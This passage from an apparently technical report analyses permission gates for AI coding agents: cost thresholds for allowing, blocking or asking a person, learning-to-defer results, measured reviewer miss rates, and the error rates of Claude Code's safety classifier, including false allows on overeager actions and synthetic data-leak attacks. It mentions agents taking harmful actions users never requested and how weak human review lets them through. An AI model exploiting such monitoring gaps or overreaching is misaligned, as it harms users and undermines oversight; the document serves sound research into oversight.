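The cost rule transferred because it depends on how bad each type of error is, not on where the instructions come from. Safety Sentry and CATWAY still stopped harmful cases in new domains, although the samples were small. The boundary between allowing and asking was less reliable. Safety Sentry asked too often on Mailu, and the vote-only version of Derner's gate did the same on the new robots.

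Derner measured the effect of local labels by refitting ν on the new robots' instructions. For four of the six configurations, the household value was at most 0.10 worse per instruction than the refitted one, which was within the margin he had set in advance. The result was inconclusive for Haiku without reasoning, and the household value was 0.232 worse for Gemma without reasoning. He did not compare CATWAY's fused probabilities with a version fitted on local labels, so it is unknown how much local labels would improve them.

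Unlabelled data was not a safe substitute. Derner estimated the new mix of conditions from the model's answers and adjusted the probabilities to match, a correction suited to label shift. This raised CATWAY's cost from 0.052 to 0.213 on the new robots and from 0.120 to 0.303 on TRUST-NAV. The correction assumes that only the mix changes, but the instructions within each condition had changed too.

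A developer could therefore start with a frozen gate that uses fused probabilities, then label local cases near the boundary between allowing and asking. To show that the gate executes fewer than 1% of unsafe instructions in the new domain, the developer would need to test it on 299 unsafe local examples and find that it executes none of them. Derner suggests monitoring the share of unanimous votes until those labels exist, along with how often people confirm an instruction unchanged after the gate asks about it. A rise in these confirmations would suggest that the gate asks too often, but he has not tested this as a warning sign.

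## What a question to a person achieves

The thresholds of 0.20 and 0.98 are right only if the person answers every question correctly. People sometimes approve harmful actions, and if they do so often enough, asking them does more harm than good.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* takes the person's errors into account. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the classifier's uncertainty would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the classifier should decide.

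Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary rejection is a special case of learning to defer. When the classifier passes a case to a person, learning to defer counts the loss from that person's decision, while ordinary rejection counts a fixed loss. The two are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be if the person were never wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors cost the same and asking is free. The classifier should hand over a case *x* if

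P(person is right | *x*) ≥ probability of the most likely class

If the classifier's top probability is 0.90, it should hand the case to a person who gets 95% of such cases right, but not to one who gets 85% right.

Asking a person can improve decisions even if the person is less accurate than the classifier overall. Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who had information that the classifier lacked, then reversed some of the decision-maker's decisions about one group, such as younger defendants in a data set on reoffending. This made the decision-maker less accurate than the classifier. The best combinations of the two still did better than either alone, because the classifier learned to pass the decision-maker more cases from the group that the decision-maker judged reliably. Two thresholds on *p* can't select cases this way, because they treat all cases with the same *p* alike.

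Mozannar and Sontag used a set of small images, each labelled by 50 crowdworkers. They simulated an average person by drawing one label at random for each image. This simulated person was right 95.2% of the time overall but only 91.0% of the time on cats. The table compares their method with one that estimates the classifier's and the person's confidence separately.

| Method | Decided by the classifier | Accuracy on those images | Accuracy of classifier and person together |
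|---|---|---|---|
| Learned jointly | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Separate confidence estimates | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

The joint method made 1.2 fewer errors per 100 images but asked roughly 28 more questions. It is therefore the better choice only if preventing one error is worth asking about 23 more questions. Under the penalties used earlier, the extra questions would be justified to prevent a false allow but not a false block.

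### A reviewer who misses harmful actions

Suppose again that a false allow costs 50, a false block costs 5 and a question costs 1. The person approves every acceptable action but also approves a share *m* of the harmful ones. The expected cost of asking is then

1 + 50*m*(1 − *p*)

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a cost of the same form, a fixed cost for consulting the expert plus a weight times the expert's error.

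At *p* = 0.90, the expected loss is 5 for allowing and 4.5 for blocking. For asking, it is 1.5 if the person misses 10% of harmful actions and 5.3 if the person misses 86%. The next table shows how the range in which asking is best shrinks as the miss rate *m* rises.

| Harmful actions missed | Cost of asking at *p* = 0.90 | Asking is best between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.60 and 0.978 |
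| 50% | 3.5 | 0.87 and 0.96 |
| 86% | 5.3 | No value of *p* |

The range disappears at *m* = 78%. If the reviewer is less reliable than that, the gate should allow actions above 0.91, block the rest and never ask.

The lower threshold moves much further than the upper one, because harmful actions are more common at low values of *p* and each missed one costs 50. At *m* = 10%, the gate should already block an action with *p* = 0.50, since asking costs 3.5 and blocking costs 2.5.

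But *m* depends on the question. It is close to 0 when the gate asks users what they meant by "clean up old branches", but it can be high when the gate asks about an unfamiliar script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a set-up script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 of those the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly notes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Showing users the script's effects could therefore improve the gate's decisions more than moving a threshold would.

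### How often people approve harmful actions

According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts. The Anthropic announcement of August 2026 gives a figure of 97% and reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were acceptable, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Measuring how many harmful actions people miss requires showing them actions already known to be harmful.

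Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands. The four counts below are derived from the published totals.

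| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The example above uses the testers' miss rate of 86%, at which asking is never worthwhile.

The testers would also have been a poor backup for the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, these rates would have been about equal.

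The study probably overstates how often a developer would miss a dangerous command at work. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and a company that sells the classifier designed the comparison. The study also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked harmless ones.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study from the same month, found lower miss rates. Participants saw prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, and approved 96 of 238 (40%) in one group, 142 of 308 (46%) in another and 133 of 199 (67%) in a third, which had written its own permission policies. The third group saw prompts only for actions that its policies routed to a question, so the comparison doesn't show that writing policies makes people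 less careful. With the example's costs, asking is best between 0.84 and 0.97 if the miss rate is 40%, but only between 0.90 and 0.94 if it is 67%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

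### The error rates of Claude Code's classifier

The classifier's own error rates depend heavily on the test set. The next table shows Anthropic's earlier figures for the fast filter and the full two-stage system, with 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

| Test set | Cases | Error | Filter alone | Both stages | Interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | False block | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3%–0.5% |
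| Real overeager actions | 52 | False allow | 6.6% | 17% | 8%–30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False allow | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4%–7% |

The false-block rate is precise, but the true false-allow rate for overeager actions could easily be about half the measured 17% or almost twice it. (The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) The 52 actions also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing.

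Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The later study suggests that few people review that carefully, but Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

In August, Anthropic added results from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic revised the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a far higher miss rate, which they attribute to the different workload.

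### More questions, worse answers

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Still, evidence from medicine shows a similar decline. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study of mammogram readings in which radiologists' recall, the share of positive cases they identify, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. The paper's method decides which cases to defer using a model of the expert in which accuracy can vary with workload.

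*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem by comparing a gate that asks its reviewer five questions a day with one that asks five hundred. The reviewer who gets five hundred may be so used to approving harmless actions that they approve a harmful one too.

The effect can reverse a decision that looks right for each action separately. Suppose a gate handles 20 actions a day with *p* = 0.90 and 200 with *p* = 0.97. If the person misses 10% of harmful actions, asking has the lowest expected loss for both groups. The table compares asking about all 220 actions with asking only about the 20 riskier ones and allowing the rest.

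| Policy | Miss rate | Harmful actions run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about 20, allow 200 | 10% | 6.2 | 330 |
| Ask about all 220 | 10% | 0.8 | 260 |
| Ask about all 220 | 40% | 3.2 | 380 |
| Ask about all 220 | 86% | 6.9 | 564 |

If the extra questions raise the miss rate to 40%, asking about everything still stops more harm but is no longer worth the interruptions. At a miss rate of 86%, asking about everything lets more harmful actions through than asking about 20 actions. The needless questions Safety Sentry asked on the unfamiliar email server could therefore also make people miss harmful actions.

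People may replace approval with other kinds of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. An interruption can stop a bad plan, but it can't undo a deletion that has already happened.

### Asking only when help would matter

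Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, propose a way to limit questions without assuming that every answer helps. "Support" can be a person's reply, a database query or any other outside help. They want the agent to ask as rarely as possible while keeping the *missed-support error* below a target α:

missed-support error = P(agent acts alone | support would have improved its output)

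The best rule is to ask when the probability that support will help is above a threshold. Every question adds the same amount to the total, so the agent should ask where support is most likely to help.

Nobody knows this probability in advance, and the agent finds out whether support helps only when it asks. The algorithm therefore asks some questions at random:

1. Compute a score that estimates how likely support is to help.
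2. Ask if the score is at or above the current threshold. Otherwise, ask with a small probability μ.
3. After asking, check whether the support improved the output.
4. If it did, adjust the threshold.

Suppose μ is 10%, the target α is 20% and the step size is 0.01. If support helps on a case below the threshold, that case represents ten similar cases, nine of which the agent would have handled alone. The threshold falls by 0.01 × 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.07, so the agent asks more often. If support helps on a case above the threshold, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The rises and falls balance when the agent misses 20% of the cases in which support would have helped.

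Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error stays below α plus a margin, even if the distribution of cases changes arbitrarily. This is attractive for a gate in a new domain, but the margin shrinks slowly. With μ = 10%, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases where support would have helped, and still about 6 points after 100,000. The guarantee also applies only to the error over the whole stream, so the error can be much higher for a while after a shift.

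Tests of the method covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three language models as agents. A stronger language model played the human helper on the mathematics problems. In the baseline, the agent decided for itself when to ask. The table shows five of the twelve combinations of task and model, and its last column gives the share that an agent would miss if it asked equally often but at random.

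| Agent and task | Support would help | Agent asked | Helpful support missed | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 16.8% | 28.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tables | 16.7% | 30.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tables | 24.0% | 76.4% | 10.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |

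In the first two rows, the agent chose its questions no better than chance. This is a good reason to put the decision to ask in a separate gate.

For each of the twelve combinations, Kiyani and colleagues set α to the agent's own miss rate and compared how often each method asked. The error approached this target in all twelve. In all twelve, a score learned from a numerical representation of the input also led to fewer questions than the agent asked, and a score that combined this representation with the agent's stated confidence did so in eleven. Stated confidence alone was unreliable and sometimes led to far more questions than the baseline.

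These results measure efficiency at target miss rates as high as 71%. An operator who wanted to miss only 5% of the useful questions would have to ask more often, and the experiments don't show how much more. The method also needs a way to tell whether support helped. In three of the four tasks, the researchers checked this by comparing the outputs with known right answers, which a gate doesn't have when a person approves an action.

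### Answers as labels

Answers to a gate's questions could supply the new labels that recalibration needs after a conditional shift. But a gate that asks only about actions scored between 0.20 and 0.98 collects no answers about actions scored above 0.98, where an undetected rise in harmful actions would do the most damage.

Random questions can fill this gap. Suppose the gate asks about 100 of 1,000 actions because of their scores, and 30 are harmful. It also asks about a random tenth of the other 900, and 2 of those 90 are harmful. Counting all answers equally gives a harmful share of 32/190, or 17%. But each random answer represents ten actions, so the correct estimate is (30 + 2 × 10)/1,000, or 5%. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on two answers, and the random questions nearly double the reviewer's work.

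Wrong answers are harder to correct. Suppose the gate asks about 1,000 actions with *p* = 0.90, and the person approves all 900 acceptable actions and 86 of the 100 harmful ones. A developer who recalibrates on these answers will raise *p* from 0.90 to 0.986, which is above the allow threshold. The gate will then allow all such actions without asking, although one in ten is still harmful.

A developer who knows the person's miss rate, *m*, can calculate the true share of harmful actions by dividing the rejected share by 1 − *m*, which here gives 1.4%/0.14 = 10%. The developer can estimate *m* by planting harmless test prompts that look dangerous, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The result is sensitive to that estimate, since assuming a miss rate of 80% instead of 86% would give 7%. Independently checking a random sample of the answers avoids this correction and shows which kinds of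 action the person judges well enough for the gate to ask about.
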